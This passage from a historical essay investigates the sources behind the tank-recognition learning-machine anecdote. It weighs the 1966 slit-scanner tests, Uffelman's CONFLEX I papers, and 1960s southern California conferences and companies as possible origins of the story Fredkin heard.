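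The slit-scanner tests of 1966 did use photographs of tanks and a machine that learned from its errors. The tests may have been less secret than the CIA's deletions suggest. Their engineers had planned to use the CONFLEX I computer, and *Machine Recognition of Patterns* lists two papers by M. R. Uffelman, one on CONFLEX I and another called "Target detection, prenormalization, and learning machines". The second, which Kanal reviewed, is probably a public account of the same research. However, the 1966 backgrounds came from many landscapes, not from one field with the tanks removed, and the filters corrected for overall brightness.

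The speaker Fredkin heard may have had nothing to do with any of these groups. *Proceedings of the Western Joint Computer Conference* (1961) comes from a large meeting in Los Angeles that May, about half a century before his email. In 1963 the California Institute of Technology, in nearby Pasadena, hosted a symposium on self-organizing systems, a term that then included learning networks. Its program committee had members from Northrop, Space-General, General Precision and Ford, so southern California had companies interested in such machines and in military contracts. The member from Ford was Joseph Hawkins, who had worked with Munsey on finding cars in aerial photographs. Ford had owned Philco since 1961, but Hawkins and Munsey's photo reader used rules worked out by hand, so it doesn't fit Fredkin's description.
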